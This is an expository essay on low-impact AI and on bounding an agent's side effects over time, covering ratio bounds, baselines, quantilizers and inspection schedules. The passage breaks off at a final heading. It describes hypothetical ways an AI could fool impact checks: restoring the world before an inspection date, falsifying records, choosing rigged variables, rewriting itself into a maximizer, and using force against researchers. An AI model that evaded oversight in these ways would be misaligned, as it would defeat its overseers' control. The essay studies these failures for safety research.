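# Bounding an AI agent's side effects over time

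## What a limit on side effects has to specify

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI agent causes and that its task did not call for. An agent here means any program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers working on "low-impact" or "reduced-impact" AI look for rules that keep such changes small. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) explain in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that these rules are attractive because designers could then give even a very powerful agent a crude goal, such as making paperclips or filtering spam, without first writing down everything else that people value.

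Defining "small" side effects takes more than one number. A usable limit has to specify how much disturbance is tolerable, when someone measures it, and how sure the agent must be of staying within the limit. Forum posts on reduced impact, papers on side-effect penalties, and the mathematics of controlling random processes each cover part of this, but no text seems to combine the parts into one rule.

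### The broom and the cauldron

The usual illustration comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) retells the scene as a story about a computer program. Mickey writes a scoring function that gives credit for a full cauldron, and the broom looks for the action with the highest expected score.

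The broom can keep pouring even though extra buckets earn nothing, because it maximizes the expected score and can't be completely sure that the cauldron is full. There might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Suppose the broom puts the probability at 99.9%, and one more bucket would raise that to 99.91%. The bucket adds 0.0001 to the expected score and nothing in the score counts against pouring, so the broom pours. The same reasoning applies to the next bucket.

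A deadline doesn't remove the incentive to put more effort into a task. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Task goal* supposes that Mickey, in *Fantasia*, wants the broom to fill the cauldron by 1 pm. The broom can keep pouring until then, since a faulty camera or corrupted memory could always be misleading it about the water level. For every plan, there is another that takes more effort and has a very slightly better chance of success. The entry proposes that the broom carry out some plan that leaves the cauldron at least 90% full with at least 95% probability. Once a plan meets both thresholds, no other plan counts as better.

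That covers the task but not the rest of the world. The broom could flood the workshop and still satisfy the 90% and the 95%, and the rule doesn't forbid it to destroy the world after 1 pm. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, from a wiki on AI alignment, describes a version in which the agent uses a self-replicating robot to fill the cauldron, and the robot goes on to flood inhabited areas. So the period over which a task's side effects matter is separate from the task's deadline and can extend far beyond it.

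Arbital also describes a weakness of thresholds. An agent that only has to reach a certain level of expected success can do so by rewriting itself into an agent that maximizes expected success with no threshold, because the original threshold doesn't limit how hard the agent may try.

### Baseline, world state, window and horizon

A side effect is something that would not have happened in a baseline course of events, either one without the agent or one in which the agent is present but does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein use as their baseline the world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the agent on. To give that world a definite probability that can be used in calculations, they imagine that the starting signal must travel along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline then consists of the worlds in which the signal is blocked.

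A limit must also specify which differences from the baseline count. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Safe impact measure* that a one-gram mass on Earth pulls the Moon towards it with an acceleration of roughly 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. Every decision affects everything in this way, so a rule that counted affected particles would reject every plan. Adding up the mass that an agent moves also fails. The review *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) cites the example of an agent whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by mass moved, killing everyone alive would be a tiny effect in comparison. Designers therefore need to list events that people care about, such as a dam failing or a hospital losing power, and apply the limit to the probabilities of those events.

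These probabilities depend on facts that the agent may not know. Opening a sluice gate is harmless if the channel below is empty but deadly if people are camping in it. The world state is the set of all such facts about the present, whether or not the agent knows them. Some of the agent's ignorance is permanent, because tiny differences in the present can lead to large ones later. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed the result, but they would not call it high-impact, since many other trivial things could have swung an election that close. They want to limit changes that could have been predicted beforehand, so the limit applies to probabilities rather than actual outcomes.

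The measurement window is the date or period when effects count. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a slice of the future 50 years ahead for one of their measures. In the discussion of the forum post *Reduced impact AI*, one participant proposes two slices, at 50 and 60 years, and another answers that the window could be the whole interval between them. The horizon is the last moment a guarantee covers, which is year 50 for the single slice and year 60 for the other two proposals. A guarantee about every year from now on has an infinite horizon.

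"Time horizon" has an unrelated meaning in the measurement of AI capabilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the term in the May 2026 version of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* for the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR adds that this is not how long an agent can act on its own. Longer autonomous runs do make lasting side effects a practical matter, since an agent has more opportunities to cause them. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (November 2026), mentions several high-profile hacking incidents that year involving autonomous agents.

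### Penalties and constraints

An agent can be made to take account of side effects through either a penalty or a constraint. A penalty lets the agent trade impact against success at its task, while a constraint sets a fixed limit on impact that the agent may not exceed, even if exceeding it would greatly help with the task.

Armstrong and Levinstein use a penalty. Their agent maximizes

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

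where u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ sets how heavily impact weighs. They want u to have a ceiling that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty. Otherwise a large enough gain in paperclips would pay for any amount of damage. R has no ceiling.

The difficulty is choosing μ. The obvious procedure is to start with a μ so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent could stay idle through a million steps, and that the next step could skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. Invented numbers for the broom show how this can happen. Carrying a few careful buckets half fills the cauldron (u = 0.5) and wets the floor a little (R = 1). Running a pump fills the cauldron (u = 1) and soaks the room (R = 1.5).

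| Plan | u | R | U at μ = 1 | U at μ = 0.7 | U at μ = 0.6 | U at μ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful buckets | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Pump | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The broom stays idle until μ falls below 2/3, then switches on the pump. It never chooses the careful buckets at any value of μ, because they beat doing nothing only when μ is below 0.5, and at those values the pump beats both. Under a constraint of R ≤ 1.2, the broom chooses the careful buckets.

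A constraint gives the agent no reason to do less damage once it is below the limit. If a third plan reached u = 0.99 with R = 0.1, a broom under a limit of 1.6 would still choose the pump to gain the last hundredth of success, whereas a penalty with any μ above about 0.007 would favour the gentler plan. But an agent that minimizes its impact tries as hard as it can to bring it close to zero, and Arbital cautions that this effort might have pathologies of its own. Neither method helps when every useful action has a large impact, in which case a constrained agent does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein regard this situation as the central failure of tuning μ. The mere fact that the AI did something might be reported and discussed, and might then affect economic policy or the development of AI itself.

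The constraint is the more natural form for a guarantee, which concerns what the agent will not do. The value of μ alone doesn't determine how much damage the agent will accept, because that also depends on what the agent would gain by causing it.

### Three quantities to choose

Naiff and Goel divide the problem of low impact into a default world, a measure of impact and a model that predicts the effects of actions. With those in place it is possible to compare two futures. The designer must then decide how different they may be, and for that has to choose three quantities:

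- The tolerated ratio κ, a number greater than 1. No listed event may become more than κ times likelier than under the baseline, or less than 1/κ times as likely. Without a κ, either the smallest change breaks the rule, which forbids every action, or no change does.
- The measurement window. Without one, the same plan can pass or fail depending on the date of the check, since a schedule that slowly wears out a dam looks harmless next month and ruinous in thirty years.
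- The required certainty c(t), the least probability, over the agent's beliefs about the world state, with which the ratio bound must hold for effects at time t. Without it the agent has to be completely certain, which it never is, and it ends up either idle or checking forever, like the broom with its buckets.

The ratio has a precedent in Armstrong's forum post *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, which keeps a ratio of this kind between 1/100 and 100. The window sometimes enters unannounced, for instance through a discount factor (a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of each later period). The certainty threshold resembles the 95% in *Task goal*, moved from the task to its side effects. Joining the three in one formula is a synthesis, and none of these works contains it. Write r(t, w) for the probability of a listed event at time t with the agent,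 divided by its probability under the baseline, when the world state is w. The rule is then

$$P_w\left(\tfrac{1}{\kappa} \le r(t,w) \le \kappa\right) \ge c(t)$$

for every listed event and every t in the window. The outer probability runs over the agent's beliefs about w. Because c depends on t, the designer may ask for 99% certainty about next year and settle for less about the distant future.

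### The dam

Suppose an agent schedules a city's water works. Its task is to keep the taps running as cheaply as possible, and each day it decides how much water to release from the reservoir, which pumps to run and when to fill the storage tanks. A dam stands upstream. Under the baseline, in which the city's engineers keep to their present timetable, the dam has a 1% chance of failing each year. This 1% is a hazard, which is the chance that an event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. The failure is an absorbing event, meaning that nobody can undo it, so each year's 1% applies only if the dam is still standing.

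The agent can change the hazard unintentionally. Because electricity is cheap at night, it may pump hard for a few hours and then stop. The water level behind the dam then rises and falls faster than before, which damages the structure. With κ = 2 and a window of one year, the chance of failure under the agent must lie between 0.5% and 2%. A schedule that raises it to 1.5% has a ratio of 1.5 and passes, while one that raises it to 3% fails.

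A schedule that cut the chance of a dam failure to 0.4% would also fail, which looks perverse. The rule has a lower limit because it measures change, not harm. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that people really want low *negative* impact, but they see no way to define the negative impacts in advance. A designer could reasonably drop the lower limit for an event as plainly bad as a dam failure.

Now suppose the agent is unsure what its schedule does to the dam, because it thinks there is a 4% chance of a hidden crack. Suppose also that the engineers' slow timetable doesn't affect the crack, so the baseline chance of failure in the first year is 1% either way. Under the agent's schedule, that chance is 1.2% for a sound dam and 3% for a cracked one. The ratio to the baseline is therefore 1.2 or 3, and the bound of κ = 2 holds with a probability of 96%. The average chance of failure over the agent's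 beliefs is 0.96 × 1.2% + 0.04 × 3%, or about 1.27%, which is well within the bound even though the schedule would exceed it if the dam were cracked. If the designer has set c at 95% for the first year, the agent may go ahead. At 99%, it has to find out about the crack first or move the water more slowly.

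## Comparing the world with the agent to the world without it

The dam example used two assumed probabilities of failure, one under the agent's schedule and one under the engineers' timetable. Only one of those two worlds will exist. To represent the other, a designer can use the blocked starting signal that Armstrong and Levinstein imagine.

### A switch that almost always works

Let X be the event that the signal reaches the AI, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. Armstrong and Levinstein want X to be almost certain, since people who build an AI want to use it. The comparison still works, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely its condition is. Even if the chance of a blocked signal is one in a billion, the chance that the dam fails *given* a blocked signal could still be, say, 1%.

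For each listed variable Z, such as whether the dam fails this year, the agent estimates the probability of every value a twice, once given X and once given ¬X. The rule is

$$\frac{1}{\kappa} \le \frac{P(Z=a \mid X)}{P(Z=a \mid \neg X)} \le \kappa .$$

Armstrong uses the ratio for a slightly different purpose in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*. There, X is the event that a second AI is running, and the ratio determines which variables the first AI may use to define a goal. Applying the ratio to the agent's own switch is an adaptation, although the discussion under the post comes close to it.

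The list of variables is essential because the ratio doesn't work for completely described worlds. A complete description includes whether the AI is running, so it has probability zero either given X or given ¬X. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore sort worlds into cells by the values of chosen variables and treat worlds in the same cell as equivalent, which they call coarse-graining. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody especially wants to protect these variables, but Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. They expect to need millions if not billions of variables. They exclude any that are too closely tied to whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity consumption, but accept the whole county's consumption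 if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

Armstrong applies the ratio to combinations of values, which is stricter than checking one variable at a time. Suppose that under the baseline the dam and the hospital's power supply each fail independently with probability 1%, so both fail with probability 0.01%. The agent then makes both depend on one pump. Each still fails with probability 1%, but they always fail together. The ratio for each failure alone is 1, while the ratio for a double failure is 100.

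### The asteroid and the laser

Armstrong devised the ratio while working on how low-impact AIs could achieve something large. Deflecting an asteroid with a laser is a huge impact, so a single low-impact AI wouldn't do it. Armstrong and Levinstein divide the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice supplies the laser's x-coordinate and cares only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway because it has no y-coordinate, so giving the correct x changes little, and she gives it. Bob does the same with y. Since both AIs are in fact running, the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

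This fails if the AIs are robots that can walk around and see each other. Alice would have to explain away the sight of Bob being active, and her behaviour would become undefined. So in the later version each AI writes the goal of a robot, using only variables whose probabilities change by less than a factor of 100 when the other AI is running. "Another robot is walking about" fails this test because it is nearly impossible with the other AI off. "The asteroid hits the Earth" passes because Armstrong supposes that correct aim cuts the odds of impact by a factor of only about ten, since the laser is imperfect and the asteroid might have missed anyway. He says he isn't sure the idea is sound.

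Vanessa Kosoy raises a different doubt in the discussion of *Paper on reduced impact ideas*. Given a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, a safe program that only answers mathematical questions could find the coordinates. Without that model, the AI has to work out the physics itself, and a "correct" coordinate might influence the world in a way nobody intended. According to a reply, the asteroid example illustrates how two uncoordinated AIs can limit their impact and is not a plan for deflecting an asteroid.

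The tolerance of 100 leaves room for the wanted effect, but also for unwanted effects just as large. A comment under *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* objects that a hundredfold increase isn't safe for something like nuclear war. The repair offered there lowers the tolerance to 2 and exempts the asteroid. Let A be the event that someone announces, a week later, that the asteroid missed. The rule then compares only worlds in which that announcement comes:

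$$\frac{1}{2} \le \frac{P(Z=a \mid X, A)}{P(Z=a \mid \neg X, A)} \le 2 .$$

Striking "the asteroid hits" from the list wouldn't be enough, because the laser also changes the probability of events that depend on a hit. In an invented example, the chance of a hit is 50% without the laser and 5% with it, and the world's harvest fails with a probability of 80% after a hit and 1% after a miss. The laser therefore cuts the overall chance of a failed harvest from 40.5% to 4.95%, a factor of about eight, which breaks a tolerance of 2. If the comparison is conditioned on a miss, the chance of a failed harvest is 1% with or without the laser, and the plan passes.

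The repaired formula places no limit on the AI's effects in futures where the announcement never comes, which here have a probability of 5%. Requiring the same ratio given ¬A would limit those effects too.

Armstrong and Levinstein use the same device for stock tips. An AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or a random selector picks one if the AI is off. A is the announcement, a year later, that the chosen stock beat all the others, which has a probability of 1/1000 without the AI. They call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes likely something that could have happened anyway. They don't want A to be too improbable without the AI, since the world used for comparison would then be strange. A also must not be part of the AI's goal, because an AI told to make the announcement happen could do so without picking a good stock.

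### A ratio or a difference

Multiplying the upper half of the rule by its denominator gives the guarantee that a designer wants for any listed event E:

$$P(E \mid \text{agent}) \le \kappa \cdot P(E \mid \text{baseline}).$$

The dam's baseline probability of failure is 1%, so κ = 2 caps it at 2%, but κ = 100 caps it at 100%, which on its own doesn't restrict the agent. The objection about nuclear war is therefore even stronger than it sounds. The rule does restrict the agent slightly if "the dam holds" is also a listed event. Its baseline probability is 99% and may not fall below 0.99%, so the probability of failure can't exceed 99.01%.

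The obvious alternative is to limit the difference between the two probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein's first formula for impact does this. With V as the combination of values that defines a cell, it is

$$R = \max_V \left| P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X) \right| .$$

The table shows the range that each rule allows for a single event when the event and its opposite are both on the list.

| Baseline chance | Ratio, κ = 2 | Ratio, κ = 100 | Difference of at most 1 percentage point |
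| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.005% to 0.02% | 0.0001% to 1% | 0% to 1.01% |
| 1% | 0.5% to 2% | 0.01% to 99.01% | 0% to 2% |
| 50% | 25% to 75% | 0.5% to 99.5% | 49% to 51% |
| 90% | 80% to 95% | 0.9% to 99.9% | 89% to 91% |

A limit on the difference in probability allows much larger relative increases for rare events than for common ones. If the limit is one percentage point, the agent could raise the chance of a disaster from 0.01% to 1.01%, making it 101 times as likely, but could raise a coin's chance of landing heads only from 50% to 51%. A reasonable argument for this limit is that expected harm depends on the absolute increase. If a flood would kill a thousand people, one extra percentage point means ten more expected deaths whether the baseline is 0.01% or 50%.

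With a limit on the difference in probability, a designer would need a separate limit for each event, since an increase of one percentage point may be fine for a late bus but is intolerable for a nuclear war. A limit on the ratio scales with the baseline probability, so events that are rare today stay rare. It also forbids anything that is impossible in the baseline. But it is too loose for common harms, because κ = 2 lets a 40% chance of a water shortage rise to 70%. It is also hard to check for rare events. In 10,000 simulated years, a 0.01% annual risk produces one failure on average and a doubled risk produces two, which are too close to tell apart. It seems sensible to limit the ratio for catastrophes and the difference for everyday trouble.

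Using this difference as R causes another problem in the formula U = u − μR, which relies on R having no upper limit. A difference between probabilities can't exceed 1, so the penalty μR can't exceed μ. If u runs from 0 to 1 and μ is 0.5, a plan that succeeds completely and has the greatest possible impact scores 0.5, while doing nothing scores 0. That plan scores below doing nothing only if μ is above 1.

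With fine coarse-graining, the formula barely detects changes. Thirty yes-or-no variables produce about a billion cells. Suppose all are equally likely under the baseline, and the AI makes one variable certain that used to be a coin flip. Half the cells double in probability and the rest drop to zero, but each changes by less than a billionth, so R is less than a billionth too. The ratio does show the change, since it is zero for half the cells. Armstrong's earlier post *The mathematics of reduced impact* considers adding up the differences over all cells, which gives 1 in this case.

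Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures does use a ratio. This measure, R, is the share of the data about some future period that an ideal observer would need before the expected ratio between the two probabilities, in either direction, exceeded 10. As written, a larger impact gives a smaller R because the observer notices sooner, so a designer would have to reverse the measure before subtracting it from u.

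### Quantilizers reach the same bound

Estimating all these probabilities takes a lot of work, but one kind of agent meets the upper half of the ratio bound without estimating the probability of any side effect. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this agent, Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer". A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the timetables the city's engineers might draw up, weighted by how likely the engineers are to draw up each one. It ranks the actions by expected success, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

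The actions it keeps share out all the probability in proportion to their original weights, so each becomes 1/q times likelier, and the discarded ones drop to zero. (If the cut-off falls within a group of tied actions, each of those rises by less.) Write p(a) for the trusted probability of action a. Then for any event E,

$$P(E \mid \text{quantilizer}) \le \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\, P(E \mid a) = \frac{1}{q}\, P(E \mid \text{trusted distribution}),$$

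which is the ratio bound with κ = 1/q. MIRI reports the same result for costs. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of acting on the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

Suppose there are a thousand equally likely timetables, and ten of them would wreck the dam. With q = 0.5, the agent chooses at random from the top 500. In the worst case, all ten bad timetables are among them, and the dam fails with a probability of 10/500, or 2%. With q = 0.01, the agent chooses from the top ten, which could be the ten bad ones, so the probability of failure could be 100%. These ceilings are the same as those for κ = 2 and κ = 100 with a 1% baseline.

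Unlike Armstrong's ratio, this inequality covers every event, including those nobody thought to list. But it sets only an upper limit on each event's probability, so the agent can make an event much rarer or prevent it entirely. Its baseline is also a world in which someone acts on the trusted distribution, so if the engineers' habits are dangerous, the agent may be 1/q times as dangerous. The derivation also assumes that an action has the same consequences whoever chooses it, an assumption that fails if people treat an AI's timetable differently from an engineer's.

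Quantilizers also address Arbital's worry that an agent with a success threshold might rewrite itself as a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if the trusted distribution treats that as bizarre. If that distribution gives the handover a probability of one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer will choose it with a probability of at most one in 100,000. The method depends heavily on the choice of distribution. Taylor also shows that it does badly in repeated games, and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a wiki entry, describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

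### Choosing the variables

An agent can satisfy the ratio for every listed event and still do terrible damage that isn't on the list. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong concedes that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while barely changing any country's GDP. More plausibly, it could keep the GDP readings it receives unchanged. He proposes adding more variables and measuring them in more varied ways. Armstrong and Levinstein add that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, so outwitting the designers should get harder fairly quickly. This is a reason to expect fewer loopholes, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

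But if a measure tries to include everything, heat dissipation, convection currents and the positions of air molecules will probably dominate it in the real world, according to a contribution to *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Coarse-graining may help, since an agent that can't perceive air molecules will not distinguish between worlds that differ only in where those molecules are.

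Variables can also be rigged. Armstrong's *The president didn't die* gives the example of a variable that means "nuclear war" if X happens and "peace" if it doesn't. Suppose X is the AI being switched on, and that this raises the chance of war from 1% to 99%. The variable is true with 99% probability whether or not the AI is on, so its ratio is exactly 1 and the rule measures no change. An AI that chooses its own variables might include this one, though no sensible designer would.

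*Grue, bleen and natural categories* proposes a test for such variables. For each piece of evidence e that might turn up, compute

$$\log \frac{P(X \wedge Z \mid e)\; P(\neg X \wedge \neg Z \mid e)}{P(X \wedge \neg Z \mid e)\; P(\neg X \wedge Z \mid e)} .$$

For a natural variable, this number should stay roughly the same whatever the evidence. Suppose war is independent of X and a news report raises its probability from 1% to 90%. For the variable "war", the number is 0 before and after the report. For the rigged variable, it jumps from about −9.2 to 4.4 (in natural logarithms), because the report makes the variable more likely if X is true and less likely if X is false. Armstrong accepts that the number will never stay perfectly constant with real evidence. He finds no principled way to say how much variation is too much, and he is unsure of his suggested substitute.

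Even a good list can give the AI a reason to interfere. In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky predicts that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI. Paul Christiano replies that the AI can always do nothing. If u lies between 0 and 1, the AI will never choose a plan whose expected penalty is above 1, so a measure that reliably penalizes massive nanotechnology by more than 1 rules it out. He adds that chaotic side effects don't shift the AI's probabilities, so it has nothing to cancel.

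Another commenter, wedrifid, answers with an example in which the AI can predict its effect. Researchers ask it whether a certain program ever halts. A "yes" would prove a theorem, the theorem would lead to new physics, and the physics to a new way of producing energy. Refusing to answer would probably be worse, because it would show how much the answer matters. An AI told to minimize its impact therefore has a motive to stop the researchers by force. Armstrong and Levinstein's option of exempting the AI's message removes this motive, since the comparison world then contains the same answer, but it also means that nothing limits the effects of the answer itself.

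### When people know whether the AI is on

The baseline also depends on what people do when the signal fails, since they may try again. Suppose the agent's schedule raises the dam's chance of failure from 1% to 10%, and the engineers restart the agent nine times out of ten after a blocked signal. The chance of failure given ¬X is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1%, or 9.1%. The ratio of 10% to 9.1% is about 1.1, so the schedule passes easily at κ = 2 even though it makes failure ten times more likely.

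People might also panic, because an event they thought almost impossible has just happened. Armstrong's *Humans get different counterfactuals* deals with both reactions by adding a second random barrier, Y, which blocks the signal 1% of the time. X still blocks it with some tiny probability ε, and people can't tell which barrier was responsible. If ε is one in a million, they will be 99.99% sure that it was Y, and a one-in-a-hundred event is no reason to doubt their view of the world. Such an event is also likely enough for them to plan for it, perhaps by committing not to try again at once. The AI still uses the world where X blocks the signal as its baseline, and people in that world behave as if Y had blocked it.

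People may also react to the news that the AI is running. Armstrong and Levinstein would put the AI in a sealed box to hide whether it is active. The box would also contain a person, a chatbot or some other source of sensible messages, so that a coherent answer wouldn't reveal that the AI produced it. The low-impact AI would then have a reason to imitate the chatbot perfectly and do nothing more, so Armstrong and Levinstein exempt a wanted outcome such as the stock announcement. The waterworks agent can't be hidden this way because the city has to know what is running the pumps.

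*The mathematics of reduced impact* largely sets these social effects aside. Armstrong suggests that a commitment to run a million different experiments might make any single run less remarkable, and he expects the problem to fade once such AIs are in general use. However, Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together even if none does separately. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they call this a patch for one particular problem.

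## Choosing when to measure

A plan can pass the ratio bound on one date and fail it on another. Suppose the waterworks agent's schedule raises the dam's chance of failing in the first year to 10%, after which the chance returns to the ordinary 1% a year. The table compares the chance that the dam has failed by various dates.

| Date of the check | With the agent | Baseline | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
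| End of year 1 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 10 |
| End of year 5 | 13.5% | 4.9% | 2.8 |
| End of year 10 | 17.8% | 9.6% | 1.9 |
| End of year 50 | 45.0% | 39.5% | 1.1 |

With κ = 2, the schedule fails a check in year 1 or year 5 but passes one in year 10 or year 50. It passes later because the dam becomes more likely to fail anyway over time, even though the agent does nothing new. A schedule that slowly wears the dam down can pass an early check and fail a later one.

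Instead of a single date, a designer can check several dates, a random sample of the future, or every moment as it comes.

### One date, fifty years ahead

*Reduced impact AI* starts with a test of a person's impact. If someone searched the whole world and the surrounding solar system in 50 years and found no evidence either way about whether a certain Mr. Y had existed, then Mr. Y probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein's example is a 19th-century Londoner of whom no record survives.

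For an AI, the test needs an examiner that the AI can't deceive or kill, so Armstrong makes the examiner hypothetical. The examiner is a smarter version of the AI with almost unlimited time and memory, and the real AI estimates in advance what it would conclude. The evidence, S, is the position and velocity of every particle in a thin slice of the future, 50 years from now. Nothing can get from the present to year 60 without crossing that slice. The data must be slightly inaccurate, because with perfect data and deterministic physics the examiner could reconstruct the whole past and always detect the AI.

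The AI then picks the action that minimizes

$$E'\left[\frac{P(S \mid X, B)}{P(S \mid \neg X, B)}\right],$$

where X again means that the starting signal arrives, B is background knowledge from before the start, and E′ is the average as the AI estimates it. Since the AI is almost certainly on, this is in effect an average over futures in which it is on. Its lowest possible value is 1, which requires the two sets of probabilities to be identical.

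A bound on the average ratio can miss a large increase in the probability of a rare disaster. Suppose S shows only whether the dam has failed, with a baseline probability of 1%. If the AI raises that probability to 2%, the average ratio is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.98/0.99), or about 1.01. If the AI raises it to 50%, the average is about 25. But raising a disaster's probability from 0.001% to 0.1%, a hundredfold increase, gives an average of only about 1.1. A bound on the ratio for each event would easily catch this increase.

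Armstrong's AI works in a private room, and after an hour someone overwrites its mind and shakes the room vigorously. Armstrong explains that the 50-year delay should ensure that no trace of the room's contents remains, and that a more destructive ending would allow an earlier measurement. If the measurement comes too soon, harmless traces count as impact.

This kind of measurement requires no monitoring and doesn't depend on anyone being alive in 50 years. The difficult part is the forecast. Armstrong's version requires estimating what a superior mind would infer from every particle in the slice, while a list of events requires only two probabilities for each event.

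Before year 50, the AI is largely unconstrained. One participant objects that a sufficiently advanced AI could run amok for 49 years, then spend the last year resetting the region to the state it had calculated for a world without the AI. According to a reply, this would mean putting materials back where they would have been, recreating 49 years of art and engineering, and making new people with false memories. The AI would also have to replace the light travelling away from Earth. It could catch that light with mirrors around the solar system, but then it would have to hide the mirrors. Armstrong suggests making the data more precise further from Earth, so that escaping light would be harder to fake. The objector answers that an AI asked to deal with a comet might let the comet break up into a dust cloud that hides the Earth for 49 years. Armstrong says he will have to consider this.

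Restoration is much easier against a list that a designer could actually write than against a record of every particle, where it does seem wildly impractical. If the list includes the reservoir's level in year 50, the waterworks agent can keep the reservoir nearly empty for 49 years and fill it in the final year. The city would suffer decades of shortages, but the agent would still pass the check.

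This trick doesn't work for irreversible harms. If a dam fails in year 3 and can't be rebuilt, it will still be gone in year 50. A designer can get part of the same protection for reversible harms by listing running totals, such as the number of days without water since the agent started. That total can't go down, even if the reservoir recovers by year 50. To hide the harm, the agent would have to falsify the record, so the record needs protection as well.

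### More dates

The participant who proposed the 60-year slice in the same discussion worried that the AI could plant a subtle bias in the world of year 50, perhaps by changing the chances of future AI development, and that this bias would grow into something large later. A second slice could reveal the bias once it had grown. It doesn't help with the 49 years before the first slice, and it gives the AI about nine more years of freedom if restoration takes a year. Filling the whole interval between the slices, as Armstrong suggests, removes those nine years but still leaves the AI free for the first 49.

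Checks have to be close together because the agent could restore the scene before each one. If checks come every d years and the agent needs r years to restore the scene, it can be disruptive for up to (d − r)/d of the time. With r = 1, that is 98% of the time when d is 50, 80% when d is 5, and none of it when d is 1. The designer therefore needs to know how quickly the agent could restore the scene, which is hard to estimate for an agent more capable than its designers.

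The amount of computation grows with the number of dates. Yearly checks over 50 years on a million listed events require 50 million pairs of probabilities, and more if the designer also tests combinations of events in different years.

Checks could also start earlier. The participant who proposed the second slice suggests starting the window an hour after the AI starts, when it is supposed to have finished. The AI would then have only an hour to act freely. But the traces of the room's contents would still be fresh, so Armstrong would need the more destructive ending he was trying to avoid.

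### Sampling the future

*Reduced impact in practice* (Armstrong, 2014) presents a design that Armstrong developed with Yudkowsky. Two computers sit in similarly shielded rooms. One, "run-e", calculates the digits of *e*, and someone deletes it soon afterwards. The other, "clippy", tries to make as many paperclips as possible. The same random process determines whether each computer starts.

Armstrong then imagines a superintelligence that samples data at random from the universe 50 years later. To decide whether clippy was turned on, it keeps sampling until the evidence favours one answer by 90 to 1. It does the same for run-e. Clippy counts as having reduced impact if the two questions are expected to take equal amounts of evidence. Armstrong uses likelihood ratios because the designers can't be sure that both computers had exactly the same chance of starting.

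Even a harmless computer emits some radiation, so requiring clippy to leave no evidence at all would be too strict. Run-e serves as a baseline for how much evidence a harmless computer leaves. But clippy could cheat by taking over the universe, finding out whether run-e was on, and broadcasting the answer everywhere. Evidence about run-e would then be as easy to find as evidence about clippy, so clippy would pass. Armstrong tentatively suggests fixing this by counting only evidence about run-e that isn't also evidence about clippy.

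The sample consists of facts about particles from anywhere in the universe. The date is always the same, so clippy is as free to act for 49 years as before, but it can't clean up only the places where the examiner will look. If 1% of the data carries traces of clippy, a sample of 300 items misses them all with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If only one item in a million does, the same sample almost certainly misses them. Random sampling therefore measures how widespread a change is, which is a poor guide to its importance. For example, it might miss a murder, even though it would immediately detect paperclips on every planet.

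A natural extension, not included in the 2014 design, would be to draw the date at random too. Suppose the designers secretly pick one of the next 50 years, each with equal probability. An agent that is disruptive in 49 of those years has a 98% chance of getting caught. If the same agent knew the date, it would restore everything in time and never get caught.

A hidden date works much less well against short disruptions. A single random check has a 2% chance of catching an agent that is disruptive in only one of the 50 years. That chance rises in proportion to the number of different years checked, so reaching at least 95% takes checks in 48 of them. If the rule requires only 95% certainty that a single random check will find nothing, the agent can be disruptive in two years and still comply.

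Penalizing an agent for disruption at a random date is equivalent, in expectation, to penalizing it for average disruption over time. If every year is equally likely to be chosen and the agent receives a fixed penalty whenever a check finds disruption, its expected penalty is proportional to the number of disruptive years. If near years are more likely to be chosen than distant ones, the average is weighted toward them, much as it is with a discount factor.

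The inspection year has to stay secret even after the inspection. If the designers check year 3 and the agent notices, the check does not constrain it for the next 47 years. A real inspection also finds damage only after it has happened, so a 98% chance of detection is of little use against an absorbing event. Forecasting the effects before the agent acts avoids both problems, but then the only reason to check a single year is to save computation.

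### A limit on every second

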